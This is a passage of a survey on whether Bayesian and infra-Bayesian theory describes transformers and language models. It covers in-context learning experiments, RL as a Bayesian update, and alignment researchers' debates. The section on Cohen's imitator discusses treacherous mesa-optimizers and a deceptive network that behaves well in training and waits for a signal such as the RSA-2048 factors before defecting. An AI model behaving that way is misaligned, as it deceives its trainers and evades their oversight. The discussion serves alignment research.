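Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors. They ask instead how much log loss the departures cost. A model's answer often changes when someone shuffles the examples in the prompt, which should make no difference to a Bayesian who ignores order. Chlon and colleagues split the resulting loss into two parts:

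average excess loss of one ordering = excess loss of the averaged forecast + cost of using only one ordering.

Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 60%, and the model says 55% with the examples in one order and 65% in another. The average of the two equals the Bayesian forecast, so the first part is zero. The second part is about 0.008 bits per prediction, which is the extra loss from using one order instead of averaging over both.

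Chlon and colleagues measured the excess loss in two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. After 256 coin flips, the loss on the next flip was 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's for the model with 7 billion weights, and 0.011 bits higher for the model with 14 billion. With four possible symbols instead of two, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022. To avoid forecasts near zero, they blended in 1% of a uniform forecast. The excess was larger in regression. When the smaller model continued a list of number pairs that followed a noisy line, its excess was 0.388 bits after 25 pairs and 0.131 after 100.

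Whether 0.020 bits is small depends on how long the sequence is. If the excess per flip stayed constant, it would add up to 20 bits over the next 1,000 flips, while the Bayesian predictor's own regret against the best fixed coin would grow by only about 1 bit. The language model's average regret would therefore not shrink towards zero as the Bayesian predictor's does.

These results also fit explanations simpler than Bayesian inference. Chlon and colleagues found that, with few examples, the models were much closer to the Bayesian predictor than to one that repeats the observed frequencies, which would give zero probability to any symbol that had not yet appeared. But the models were about as close to Laplace's rule, which adds one to each count. Because that rule is also a Bayesian answer, these results don't distinguish a model that infers a hidden bias from one that has learned to count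 and smooth. Other experiments showed that Qwen2.5 does count. When the researchers copied the part of its internal activity that encodes the count from one prompt into another, the forecast for the second prompt moved 85–88% of the way to the forecast for the first. Copying random parts had almost no effect.

### Where the sensitivity to order comes from

Transformers receive information about the position of each item, and Chlon and colleagues traced much of the order sensitivity to this information. They restarted the position numbering at every example in the smaller Qwen2.5 model, without changing its weights. The variance of its predictions across orderings fell by a factor of 21, but its log loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. In a control task where the first example determined the answer, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660, because the model needed to know which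 example came first.

They also trained small transformers on coin flips with different ways of encoding position. The one without any encoding necessarily gave the same forecast for every ordering of the flips, because the rest of its design ignored order. The other four networks' forecasts varied slightly with the ordering. Averaged over orderings, the loss of all five networks was only about 0.002 bits per flip higher than a Bayesian predictor's. For the worst ordering in the sample, the gap was between 0.005 and 0.010 bits.

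The benefit of averaging over orderings also varied in ordinary use. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, averaging over 16 orderings of the examples reduced the smaller Qwen2.5 model's loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212. On questions that required reading several pieces of evidence, averaging over orderings of the evidence reduced the loss per token (a word or fragment of a word) by 0.104 for Qwen2.5 and 0.010 for Llama 3.1.

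This only partly answers Falck and colleagues. Chlon and colleagues used different models and did not repeat the test with sampled continuations. They measured one prediction at a time on real data, whereas the violations in the coin experiments appeared mostly when models had to build on their own samples. The regret bound concerns only log loss on real data, but someone who wants to use a model's continuations to judge its uncertainty, or to fill in the missing patients in a medical trial, still faces the problem that Falck and colleagues found.

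### Reading a posterior from a model's continuations

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses sampled continuations to recover a network's implicit prior and posterior. A Bayes-filtered transformer is one trained on sequences from randomly chosen tasks, like the small networks in the previous section. For coin flips, the network continues a prompt many times, and the method records the share of heads in each completed sequence. If the network is Bayesian, these shares are approximately draws from its posterior over the coin's bias. An empty prompt gives draws from its prior.

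The method can reveal differences between learners that don't show up in single predictions. Suppose one learner assigns all its probability to a coin being fair, and another splits its probability equally between the coin landing heads 10% of the time and 90% of the time. Both give heads a 50% chance on the first flip, but the first learner's continuations contain about half heads, while each of the second's contains mostly heads or mostly tails.

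In a network trained on coins with every possible bias, the recovered prior and posterior were both close to the correct ones. Aswadi and colleagues also trained networks on regression, on draws of coloured balls and on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. With few training tasks, the recovered priors clustered around those tasks, as the claim about context predicts. With more tasks, the posteriors moved towards those of the general predictor, which agrees with what Raventós and colleagues found by comparing predictions.

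A network trained on eight regression tasks gave the expected posterior on those tasks, but on a new task its posterior matched neither the mixture over the eight nor the general predictor. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network's posterior really differs from both or whether their method fails there. The method works only if the order of items in the network's continuations approximately stops mattering in the long run, and nobody has a practical way to check this.

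The paper cites Falck and colleagues but does not test large language models, so it does not answer them either. It suggests that transformers can pass something like the martingale test when all their training data come from sources where order is irrelevant. If so, the violations in language models may come more from what those models learned from text or from later training than from the transformer design. Aswadi and colleagues say it is unknown whether their method would work on language models.

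### Language models and Solomonoff induction

A more ambitious version of the claim about context is that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, the mixture over all computer programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues for this mathematically and uses it to explain why the models generalize. It also derives a method for choosing the examples in a prompt, by preferring those where the model has low confidence in the right answer. The method worked in tests, but this is weak evidence for the Solomonoff claim, because many theories of learning imply that a learner should be shown what it gets wrong.

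A 2025 experiment directly tested whether models trained on text can predict the output of random programs. It used 10,000 binary sequences from the program generator built by Grau-Moya and colleagues. Several sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, received the sequences as zeros and ones separated by commas. The experiment compared GPT-2 with a transformer trained specifically on such sequences and with a set of Markov models, which predict each bit from a fixed number of preceding bits and were trained on another 10,000 sequences.

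The specialized transformer had the lowest total loss, but GPT-2 came close, and every transformer easily beat the Markov models. GPT-2's result is surprising for a model trained on web pages. However, the specialized transformer was not a strong benchmark, since it was trained for only 52,000 steps, compared with 500,000 in the original work. Larger versions of GPT-2 had a slight advantage on long sequences but did not consistently do better than smaller ones. If GPT-2 were approaching Solomonoff induction as it grew, we would expect a clearer trend.

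A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 had learned to copy. Short random programs often get stuck in loops and print the same pattern repeatedly. A predictor could find the last place where the most recent bits occurred and guess that the same bit will follow. That would work well even on loops too long for the Markov models, and it also helps predict text, so a network trained on text could learn to do it. Most of the sequences were also short, so the totals mainly reflect how well each model predicted the first few bits.

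### Training on random computation

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, ran the experiment in the other direction, training a transformer on random computation and testing it on text. The data began as random characters or repetitions of a single character. A small LSTM with random weights then read a sequence and generated a new one from it. The new sequence went into a pool, where another random LSTM might later transform it again, so some sequences passed through many random computations. The transformer trained on about 20 million sequences of 512 characters each, and no real data.

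Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible characters gives a loss of 8 bits per character. On English Wikipedia, a German book and two collections of computer code, the transformer did much better than this, and also beat the best Markov model that could be fitted to the same 512 characters. Larger transformers did better still. When Bloem went on to train one on Wikipedia or code, it reached a given level of performance about a million sequences sooner than a network starting from random weights. That comparison leaves out the earlier training on 20 million artificial sequences, which would be worthwhile only if many later tasks could benefit from it.

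The transformer was much less impressive on artificial tests. On most of them it failed to beat the Markov model, even though a short program could have predicted the data well. It did not solve one test made of random six-bit sequences, each followed by the same six bits in reverse. A perfect predictor needs only 0.5 bits per character on this test, since the first half of each pattern determines the second. Bloem acknowledges that a truly universal predictor should have no trouble with such tasks and that the word "universal" slightly overstates what the method achieves.

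These failures suggest that the network mostly learned habits that are useful on many kinds of data. Bloem's example is that a character common early in a sequence will probably be common later too. Tracking frequencies and copying repeated strings would help a lot on text and code, but neither is enough to reverse a string of bits. Random data from LSTMs helped more with predicting Wikipedia than data from the random programs of Grau-Moya and colleagues, perhaps because LSTMs allowed more computation in the same time or because their built-in biases suit language better. If the second explanation is right, part of the benefit came from the particular prior rather than from its universality.

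Bloem proves a link with universal prediction. For any number of steps n, a mixture over data that has passed through enough random LSTMs includes everything a universal computer can produce in n steps. But each step requires a suitable LSTM to be drawn at random, so the weight of the relevant part of the mixture shrinks exponentially with n. Even if one random LSTM in 1,000 were suitable, each step would add 10 bits to the regret bound. After about 410 steps, the bound would no longer guarantee anything, because it would exceed the 4,096-bit loss of uniform guessing on a sequence of 512 characters.

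Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, notes that work linking transformers to Solomonoff induction has not shown that any deployed model is close enough to the ideal mixture for the mixture's guarantees to apply. Agents also need a closer approximation than passive predictors do. Suwandi extends Li and Teng's result about rare tasks to rare actions. Suppose an environment makes up one in 1,000 training episodes, and a deployed agent always takes an action that it took in only one in 100 of those episodes. In the worst case, the two factors multiply, so the model's error there could be on the order of 100,000 times its average training error. If nothing the agent has observed distinguishes this environment from the others, only the factor of 100 applies. Low loss on ordinary text doesn't bound the error in either case.

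### Reinforcement learning as a Bayesian update

The derivation that training favours the Bayesian mixture assumes that the network minimizes log loss. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. They often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) presents training with this penalty as a Bayesian update.

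For a given question, let π₀(y) be the original model's probability of giving answer y, and let r(y) be the reward. Training looks for new probabilities π that maximize

average reward under π − β · D(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Now define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β · log Z − β · D(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy. It has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and e^(r/β) in place of the likelihood.

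Lowering β weakens the penalty, which has an effect like that of stronger evidence. Suppose the original model answers a problem correctly 10% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The optimal policy answers correctly 45% of the time with β = 0.5, 86% with β = 0.25, and over 99.9% with β = 0.1.

The resemblance to Bayes' rule is exact for the ideal policy, but the "hypotheses" are now answers, and the developer chooses the reward, which need not be the log-probability of any evidence. An ideal Bayesian update on evidence would keep a model's forecasts calibrated, but this kind of update can make them miscalibrated. For example, a model might correctly write "heads" with a probability of 60% when predicting the next flip of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If training rewards correct guesses with 1, the expected reward is 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails. With β = 0.1,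 the optimal policy writes "heads" 92% of the time. Its expected log loss on the next flip rises from 0.67 to 1.05, so a regret bound that held for the original model need not hold after such training.

The formula also gives zero probability to any answer that the original model would never produce. In practice, rare answers cause trouble too, because training learns only from answers that the model samples. Fan trained a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 on mathematical problems. With a limit of 1,024 tokens and the model's step-by-step "thinking" mode switched on, only 0.6% of its outputs contained an answer in a readable form. On 99.2% of the problems, all the sampled outputs earned the same reward, so there was nothing to learn from. Switching off the thinking mode and doubling the limit reduced this share to 60%. The formula for the ideal policy was the same in both set-ups, but training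 had much chance of approaching that policy only in the second.

Fan says that practical algorithms may not reach the ideal policy. In one experiment, two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, changed the weights in almost exactly the same direction when the sampled answers came from a distribution anchored to the original model. Without the anchor, the similarity between their directions fell from 1.00 to between 0.11 and 0.36 (0 means unrelated directions). Another method, which trains on the original model's answers and gives more weight to those with high rewards, has the same ideal target, but its direction had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 with GRPO's even with the anchor.

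Fan's framework may also explain why examples in the prompt sometimes fail to help models trained heavily by reinforcement learning. Those models learned to give high-reward answers to questions that mostly came without examples. Unless training also rewards using examples well, there is no particular reason for the answers to match a Bayesian posterior given them.

For agents that take many actions, the formula applies at each step, with the long-run value of an action in place of the reward. Fan assumes that the environment follows fixed rules and that these values are well defined. Neither the values nor the rewards can depend on the policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, going to a city becomes worse the more likely the agent is to choose it, so there is no fixed reward to put into the formula and the derivation does not hold.

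## Researchers' arguments for and against relevance

Researchers who know this theory well disagree about whether it matters for neural networks. They have argued mostly in online discussions, and very few people can judge infra-Bayesianism in detail, so counting the people on each side would tell us little. Their reasons are more useful, because many of these reasons identify a particular step that might fail when applying the theorems to neural networks. Later work has examined some of those steps.

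### A guarantee for a Bayesian imitator

One of the most detailed discussions took place in 2021, after Michael Cohen posted *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which summarizes a paper on programs that learn to imitate a person. The inner alignment problem is that a learning process might come to rely on a mesa-optimizer, a model with its own goals. Such a model could predict correctly for a long time and then make a false prediction that serves its goals.

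Cohen's imitator is a Bayesian algorithm that keeps many models of the person it imitates. It underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the person what to do. A simplified version takes the lowest probability that any plausible model gives to each action. Suppose one model gives 70% to turning left and 30% to turning right, and another gives 50% to each. The imitator turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30% of the time and asks 20% of the time. If either model is correct, the imitator never takes an action with a higher probability than the person would. A treacherous model might give 99% to a disastrous action that the true model gives zero. As long as the true model is still among the plausible ones, the treacherous model can't make the imitator take that action and can only make it ask more often.

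The theorem limits how likely the imitator can make events that would have been unlikely if the person had acted the whole time. It holds even in an environment that never resets, and the imitator's questions to the person become rare over time. But it assumes realizability, meaning that the true model of the person must have positive prior probability. Cohen pointed out that the imitator can be bigger than the person it models, which avoids the usual problem of a learner too small to contain the truth.

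Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, worried that the imitator would have to ask too many questions. In Christiano's example there are N hypotheses and N decisions. At one unknown decision, every wrong hypothesis recommends the same disastrous action, and only the true one disagrees. At each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis disagrees with the rest, which are right. The imitator can't tell these situations apart, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions can then grow in proportion to 1/p, where p is the prior probability of the true hypothesis, and Christiano guessed that p was below 2^(−10^14). Cohen accepted the example but thought that ordinary observations would eliminate most wrong models long before such a situation arose.

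Kosoy sketched a way for the learner to ask fewer questions, assuming the person has two possible actions and always acts the same way in the same situation. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior probability of at least δ, and all the malign hypotheses together have at most ε. The learner acts if the surviving hypotheses on one side outweigh those on the other by more than ε, or if they all agree. Otherwise it asks. At first, each question eliminates about half the remaining probability. Once the remainder is down to about ε, each question still eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more. The total number of questions is on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε were one in a thousand and δ one in a million, that would be about a thousand questions, compared with up to a million in Christiano's worst case.

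Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for such a person, but saw a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more, which would make the number of questions hopelessly large. Christiano also expected that a better bound would require leaving the realizable setting, and was unsure whether infra-Bayesianism could manage that.

### One network instead of many hypotheses

Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term "inner alignment", objected instead that gradient descent produces a single network, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Cohen's imitator is safe because it acts only where many models agree, and the true model is always among them. Hubinger expected developers to keep using gradient descent however much computing power they had, because searching through all hypotheses would always be less efficient. Cohen agreed that neural networks were the harder case, because they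 come without error bounds.

Hubinger thought gradient descent finds roughly the one hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Cohen had explained elsewhere in the discussion why such a learner is worse off than a mixture even when the truth is in its class. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, and each false one makes a single confident mistake, all at different times. A learner that always trusts one surviving hypothesis could, in the worst case, pick the one that is about to fail every time and make 999 mistakes. The mixture's total loss on the same data is about 10 bits. In general, if p is the prior probability of the true hypothesis, the mixture's bound grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while the single-hypothesis learner's bound grows with 1/p.

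Kosoy saw no sharp division between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. Kosoy argued that any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense that it needs little data relative to some sufficiently rich prior. This claim is about the algorithm's behaviour. Kosoy granted that it is hard to prove such a bound on data for a given algorithm and then turn it into a safety guarantee. Kosoy suggested getting several hypotheses out of gradient descent by training repeatedly from different random weights. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way behave very similarly, so a group of them would offer little protection.

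Repeated training can miss the true hypothesis even if the runs are independent. If each run has a 1% chance of finding it, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will all miss it. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment with partly random labels, most training runs ended in functions that never appeared among the Bayesian samples, which is another reason for doubt.

Kosoy's other proposal was to train one network on many artificial environments drawn from a broad prior, such as random programs with limited running time. In each environment the network can either make a forecast or ask the user. Asking earns 0. A forecast earns

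1 − (1 − a) · max_i (p_i + b)/(q_i + b),

where p_i is the forecast probability of outcome i, q_i is the true probability, and a and b are small constants. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, a perfect forecast earns 0.1, while giving 50% to an outcome whose true probability is 1% costs about 22. The network should therefore forecast only when it is confident. Kosoy said that the formula was probably not quite right but that something similar might work.

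Under this proposal, training would teach the network to weigh many hypotheses in context, rather than make it a single hypothesis about the world. Later experiments show that this can happen on a small scale. For example, Agarwal and colleagues' transformer closely matched a mixture over far more pairings than it could have memorized. Hubinger's objection that gradient descent finds only one hypothesis therefore doesn't settle whether the resulting network can consider several.

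Hubinger also objected that nothing guarantees that the trained network will pursue the reward it was trained on. An honest network has to encode the whole intended objective, which may be complicated, while a deceptive one can have almost any simple goal and infer that good behaviour during training serves that goal. If training favours simple models, it may therefore favour the deceptive one. Kosoy answered that the objective in the proposal was not complicated, and that good performance in n artificial environments would reduce the chance of failure in a new one to about 1/n.

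Hubinger accepted this for failures that occur at random, but argued that a deceptive network could wait for a signal that the trainers could not fake. One example was the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody knew how to factor. The network could easily check the factors if they turned up later. Kosoy replied that no such signal could exist if the real environment came from the same prior as the training environments. Hubinger thought any competitive system would need text from the internet, from which it could learn the year and much else about its situation.

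Kosoy then argued that Hubinger's real objection was to realizability, which Cohen's theorem also assumes, rather than to the difference between deep learning and Bayesian inference. Hubinger did not at first see the connection, objecting that giving the truth some prior probability helps little if training finds a deceptive model with a higher one. Kosoy explained that the bounds depend on the truth's prior probability, so a Bayesian analysis can treat the real environment as if it were drawn from the prior. Hubinger agreed that realizability in this sense was the difficulty, but seriously questioned whether the assumption could hold in practice.

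Even with this agreement, treating the real world as a draw from the prior is reassuring only if the prior gives appreciable weight to the real world or environments like it. Otherwise, as Li and Teng's work on rare tasks implies, a network could do well on average and still fail in the real world. If the real world takes 1,000 bits to describe, a million artificial environments will almost certainly not include it, and flawless performance in all of them would be little evidence of how the network would do there.

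Hubinger and Kosoy also never settled whether training on artificial environments could produce a capable system. Hubinger expected later training on real data to swamp any benefit. Kosoy thought weighing hypotheses was a general enough task to learn without real data. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on random programs, and the networks did only slightly better than chance on new algorithmic tasks. This result fits Hubinger's view, but the networks were small and had not been trained to ask for help.

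### What infra-Bayesianism could add to language-model agents

A 2025 discussion addressed infra-Bayesianism more directly. Abram Demski, coauthor of *Embedded Agency*, had proposed developing a safer kind of AI that leading companies could switch to. One possible route was to scale up infra-Bayesianism, an existing theory that Demski said would need a "totally groundbreaking implementation".

Cole Wyeth thought that an infra-Bayesian system able to compete with language models would probably have to be a language model itself, with a loss function, optimizer or surrounding software modified to encourage cautious generalization. Fewer of the mathematical results would then apply, and what remained might be little more than pessimism under uncertainty. Wyeth argued that pretraining already produces a network that learns in context, and did not see what infra-Bayesianism would add to pure prediction.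 Wyeth also doubted that theorems about environments without irreversible mistakes would help anyone build a safe agent.

Suppose an agent has three learned models, which predict rewards of 8, 9 and 1 for one plan and 5 each for another. The first plan has the better average, 6 to 5, but the second has the better worst case, 5 to 1. Wyeth mentioned that some of Cohen's work already uses pessimism in roughly this way. A developer could easily add a worst-case rule to a language-model agent, but Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds would not apply to it. Those bounds hold only if the environment obeys one of the agent's laws, and all three models could be wrong in the same way. The agent could also make mistakes that it can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending money to a thief. Cohen's theorem allows for an environment that never resets, but only because the imitator can ask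 a person instead of learning by trial and error.

Kosoy does not regard making language-model agents safer as a viable route to aligned AI, and thinks researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident about which approach is promising. Kosoy also declined to discuss practical approximations of infra-Bayesianism in public, because the information could be dangerous. Wyeth accepted this but said the discussion could then go no further. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether such approximations would work.

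They also disagreed about time. Demski was responding to forecasts of very rapid progress, and Wyeth did not expect explicitly Bayesian systems, whose workings people can inspect, to match large networks at language any time soon. Kosoy thought no method was likely to make much difference within two years, but that more than 15 years probably remained. Wyeth doubted that anyone could complete a theory of agents. Kosoy said that "create" would have been a better word than "complete", and compared the goal to information theory and computational complexity, which are useful even though important conjectures in complexity theory remain unproved.

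Demski thought Wyeth's view of how to implement such an agent was too narrow, because developers could use networks similar to today's without rewarding whole chains of reasoning, much as some reinforcement learning systems learn a model of their environment and plan with it. Demski thought this might also make the agent more transparent, but called the idea very speculative. Wyeth expected such a system to struggle to catch up with language models and, by default, to be less transparent.

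They also described language models differently. Wyeth usually thinks of in-context learning as something like Solomonoff induction with a good bias, which is a version of the claim about context. Demski compared pretraining to updating a prior over circuits, which is closer to the claim about weights. On Demski's view, the winning circuits do some learning of their own, but it would be a coincidence if that learning had the same bias as the training process. The earlier two-coin examples show how the two kinds of learning can differ.

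### Would training produce an infra-Bayesian agent?

David Matolcsi, who has written explanations of infra-Bayesianism, is more doubtful about the theory. When a reader asked why training would lead to worst-case planning if the training data contain few adversaries, Matolcsi expected Kosoy to answer that the Bayesian alternative isn't available either, since no real agent has hypotheses that describe the whole world. But he suspected that an infra-Bayesian agent's laws would also need an infeasible amount of detail to work well. The agent with the bad habit illustrates this concern, because its laws protect it only if they account for nearly all the good luck in its environment.

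On this view, a real system could at most approximate either ideal, and the question is which ideal gives a clearer picture of it. According to Matolcsi, Kosoy guesses that thinking of real systems as approximate infra-Bayesians will be useful. Matolcsi guessed that only the basic Bayesian idea will help, which is that an agent updates on evidence roughly according to Bayes' rule.

The usual training objectives don't require worst-case planning. Log loss leads to the Bayesian mixture, and reinforcement learning usually maximizes average reward. Training could still produce caution if caution raised that average. For example, an agent trained on Gelb's betting game would have a reason to decline the bets, at least if the predictor could foresee its answers. But it might learn to decline only in that game, and nobody in these discussions pointed to a trained network that had learned infra-Bayesian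 planning in general.

### Is an ideal reasoner the right thing to study?

A more general objection applies to both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian ideals. In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), Richard Ngo rejects the view that Bayesian inference defines an ideal of rationality that should shape how we think about less capable agents, though he does not object to Bayesian statistics.

Ngo begins with Blockhead, an imaginary AI that consists of a giant lookup table containing the best action for every sequence of inputs that could arrive in the next million years. It would behave like a perfect superintelligence for all that time, but studying it would teach us almost nothing about advanced AI, because it does nothing like thinking. Ngo argues that an ideal Bayesian is also a different type of thing from a real reasoner. Solomonoff induction, for example, simulates every possible universe. Real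 reasoning might give the same answers in some infinite limit, but that is no reason to expect the two to have much else in common.

Ngo adds that the ideal is a poor guide in practice. In an invented dialogue, a beginner proposes to imitate an ideal Bayesian by considering every far-fetched hypothesis and calculating probabilities to as many digits as possible. The beginner also proposes to stop making predictions in advance, because an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from them. A Bayesian friend rejects each proposal as impractical. Ngo concludes that useful habits such as starting from base rates should be judged on their own merits, without support from theorems about ideal reasoners.

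One commenter replied by comparing the theory to the Carnot engine, an abstract description of the most efficient possible heat engine. Thermodynamic equations alone won't improve a car's engine, but an engineer who understands them can see where the car is wasting energy. Another commenter described working on a company's spelling and grammar checker. Its code was scattered over many files, and nobody remembered that it combined a prior with evidence. The commenter worked this out and noticed that two exponents that should have been equal were different. The difference had seemed to improve the results only because some of the test data had leaked into the training data. Fixing the evaluation and making the exponents equal improved the program considerably.

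In that story, the final shared exponent was not 1, so the repaired program still did not follow Bayes' rule exactly. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend the same kind of adjustment for false hypotheses. Bayes' rule was useful for finding the fault, but the right correction had to be determined from data.

The Carnot comparison fits part of the evidence on neural networks very well. Whatever its internal workings, no network can have a lower expected log loss than the Bayesian mixture on average over its training tasks, just as no engine can beat Carnot's limit. The experiments on small transformers also go beyond what Ngo's argument would lead us to expect. In Feder and Urbanke's tests, the mixture even predicted how badly a transformer would do when every hypothesis was false. Ngo's warning applies better to data that rarely appears in training and to conclusions about a network's internal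 workings. On such data, the mixture's expected loss puts no limit on the network's loss. A network can also match the mixture's outputs while computing them differently, as Blockhead could match a thinker's answers without thinking.

### The demand for testable predictions

Ngo's criticism reappeared in a 2025 dispute about agent foundations, the attempt to work out mathematically what agents are and what kinds are possible. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) wrote that it was hard to see how experiments would even be relevant to this work. Nobody can experiment on powerful agents that do not exist yet, and Altair thought researchers lacked understanding more than data. Altair thought they could make progress as the founders of computability theory did, with some experience of calculation but no experiments.

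An anonymous commenter objected that mathematicians can develop any number of elegant theories, and that we remember the few that turned out to describe the world. Only observation, the commenter argued, can show whether a theory is one of them. Researchers can run cheap experiments on current AI systems, which the commenter considered somewhat intelligent and somewhat agentic. If a theory doesn't apply to those systems or to people, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about the first powerful AI. The commenter also considered it an empirical question how closely such systems resemble the theory's agents, and complained that work like Kosoy's seemed to leave out the architecture, algorithms and training data behind today's AI.

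Another commenter, aysja, replied that thought and mathematics had produced many of science's basic concepts, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's analysis of simultaneity. Aysja added that most experiments fail too, so the failure rate of theories does not count especially against theory. The critic answered that those successes became established because scientists then tested them, and that a failed experiment, unlike an unused theorem, rules something out.

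Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which concerns energies too high for any experiment to reach. Altair called this a misconception and said the aim was a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked for examples. Wyeth offered the prediction that language models, without further training, would be reasonably good at predicting the output of random programs. The GPT-2 experiment had borne this out. Wyeth also cited Bloem's result that training on random computation helps with text.

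Wyeth's example is a real prediction but a weak test, since a network that had only learned to copy repeated patterns would also pass it. The small-transformer experiments would have been a better answer to Showell, because they tested exact theoretical predictions of how badly a network should do on data outside its hypothesis class, and the measurements could easily have contradicted them. But those predictions come from ordinary Bayesian theory, and nobody in the dispute offered a comparable one from infra-Bayesianism.

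### Why Kosoy starts with learning in general

In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy said that one reason for working at such a general level is that nobody has a good mathematical theory of deep learning. Theorists have largely solved some older methods, such as support vector machines, but they can't describe the class of hypotheses that neural networks learn. They can prove that in some situations one network can't feasibly learn what another computes. Since networks often succeed on real problems, the world must have some property that makes it learnable, but no one has identified it. Kosoy hopes that others will eventually solve this problem and that the solution can then be added to the general theory. In an earlier comment, Kosoy said that researchers would more likely than not have a pretty good theory of deep learning within a decade.

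Even with such a theory, Kosoy would want a more general one, because today's algorithms may not lead to human-level AI and because questions such as what it means for a system to be aligned do not depend on a particular algorithm. The general theory should also cover people, because an AI might have to learn their values by treating them as agents. Kosoy also worries that an AI powerful enough to defend against dangerous AIs would have to work far outside its training data, where it is very unclear whether current methods would keep it aligned.

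These are reasons to do the research whether or not it predicts anything about current networks, but they don't show that it does. They also don't meet the anonymous critic's demand for a way to find out whether the theory is wrong. The gap in deep learning theory could count against starting with general theorems. If networks succeed because of an unknown property of the world, a theorem that leaves out that property may be a very poor description of what they do.

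A commenter on Demski's proposal argued separately that unfinished theory could be useful because AI systems may soon do much of the research on alignment. Even a badly incomplete research programme would give people specific problems to ask these systems to work on. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. This argument depends on human researchers having chosen good questions, so they would still need to find out whether the theory describes real systems.

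### Learning mechanics

A rival programme studies neural networks directly. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is already emerging and propose calling it learning mechanics. It would describe how training changes a network's weights, much as physics describes how forces move objects.

Simon and colleagues are optimistic because researchers can measure everything that happens in training. Researchers know the network's design, the data, the loss and the rule that updates the weights, and they can record every weight at every step. All of these interact in complicated ways, but physicists deal with similar complexity by solving simplified cases, taking limits and looking for laws about averages. Simon and colleagues find that the same methods work in deep learning. Theorists can solve the training of some simple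 networks exactly and can describe what happens as networks become infinitely wide. Simple formulas predict how a network's error falls as its size and training data grow. Developers can also choose some training settings on a small network and use them on a much larger one.

The programme's standard is close to the one Showell wanted: its claims should be quantitative, experiments should clearly confirm every major development, and it should be explicit about where it stops working. But learning mechanics gives up much of what Kosoy is looking for, because it puts accurate predictions of typical behaviour ahead of rigorous worst-case bounds. Kosoy's agenda builds on statistical and computational learning theory. According to Simon and colleagues, the guarantees from these fields suited simpler models but cannot explain why neural networks perform as well as they do.

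Non-realizability is less of an obstacle for a theory of this kind. The weight-update rule is the same whether or not any setting of the weights reproduces the true process, so researchers can study the rule's effects without assuming that one does. The earlier gradient descent calculation for two coins is a very simple example.

However, predictions about averages can miss the failures that matter most for safety. A formula could accurately predict a network's average loss even if the network fails badly on a rare task. Simon and colleagues want their theory to support safety work, partly by helping researchers understand the internal workings of networks and partly by describing the technology clearly enough to make it easier to regulate. But they acknowledge that theory still plays little part in everyday deep learning practice, and that developers found most of their training methods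 by trial and error.
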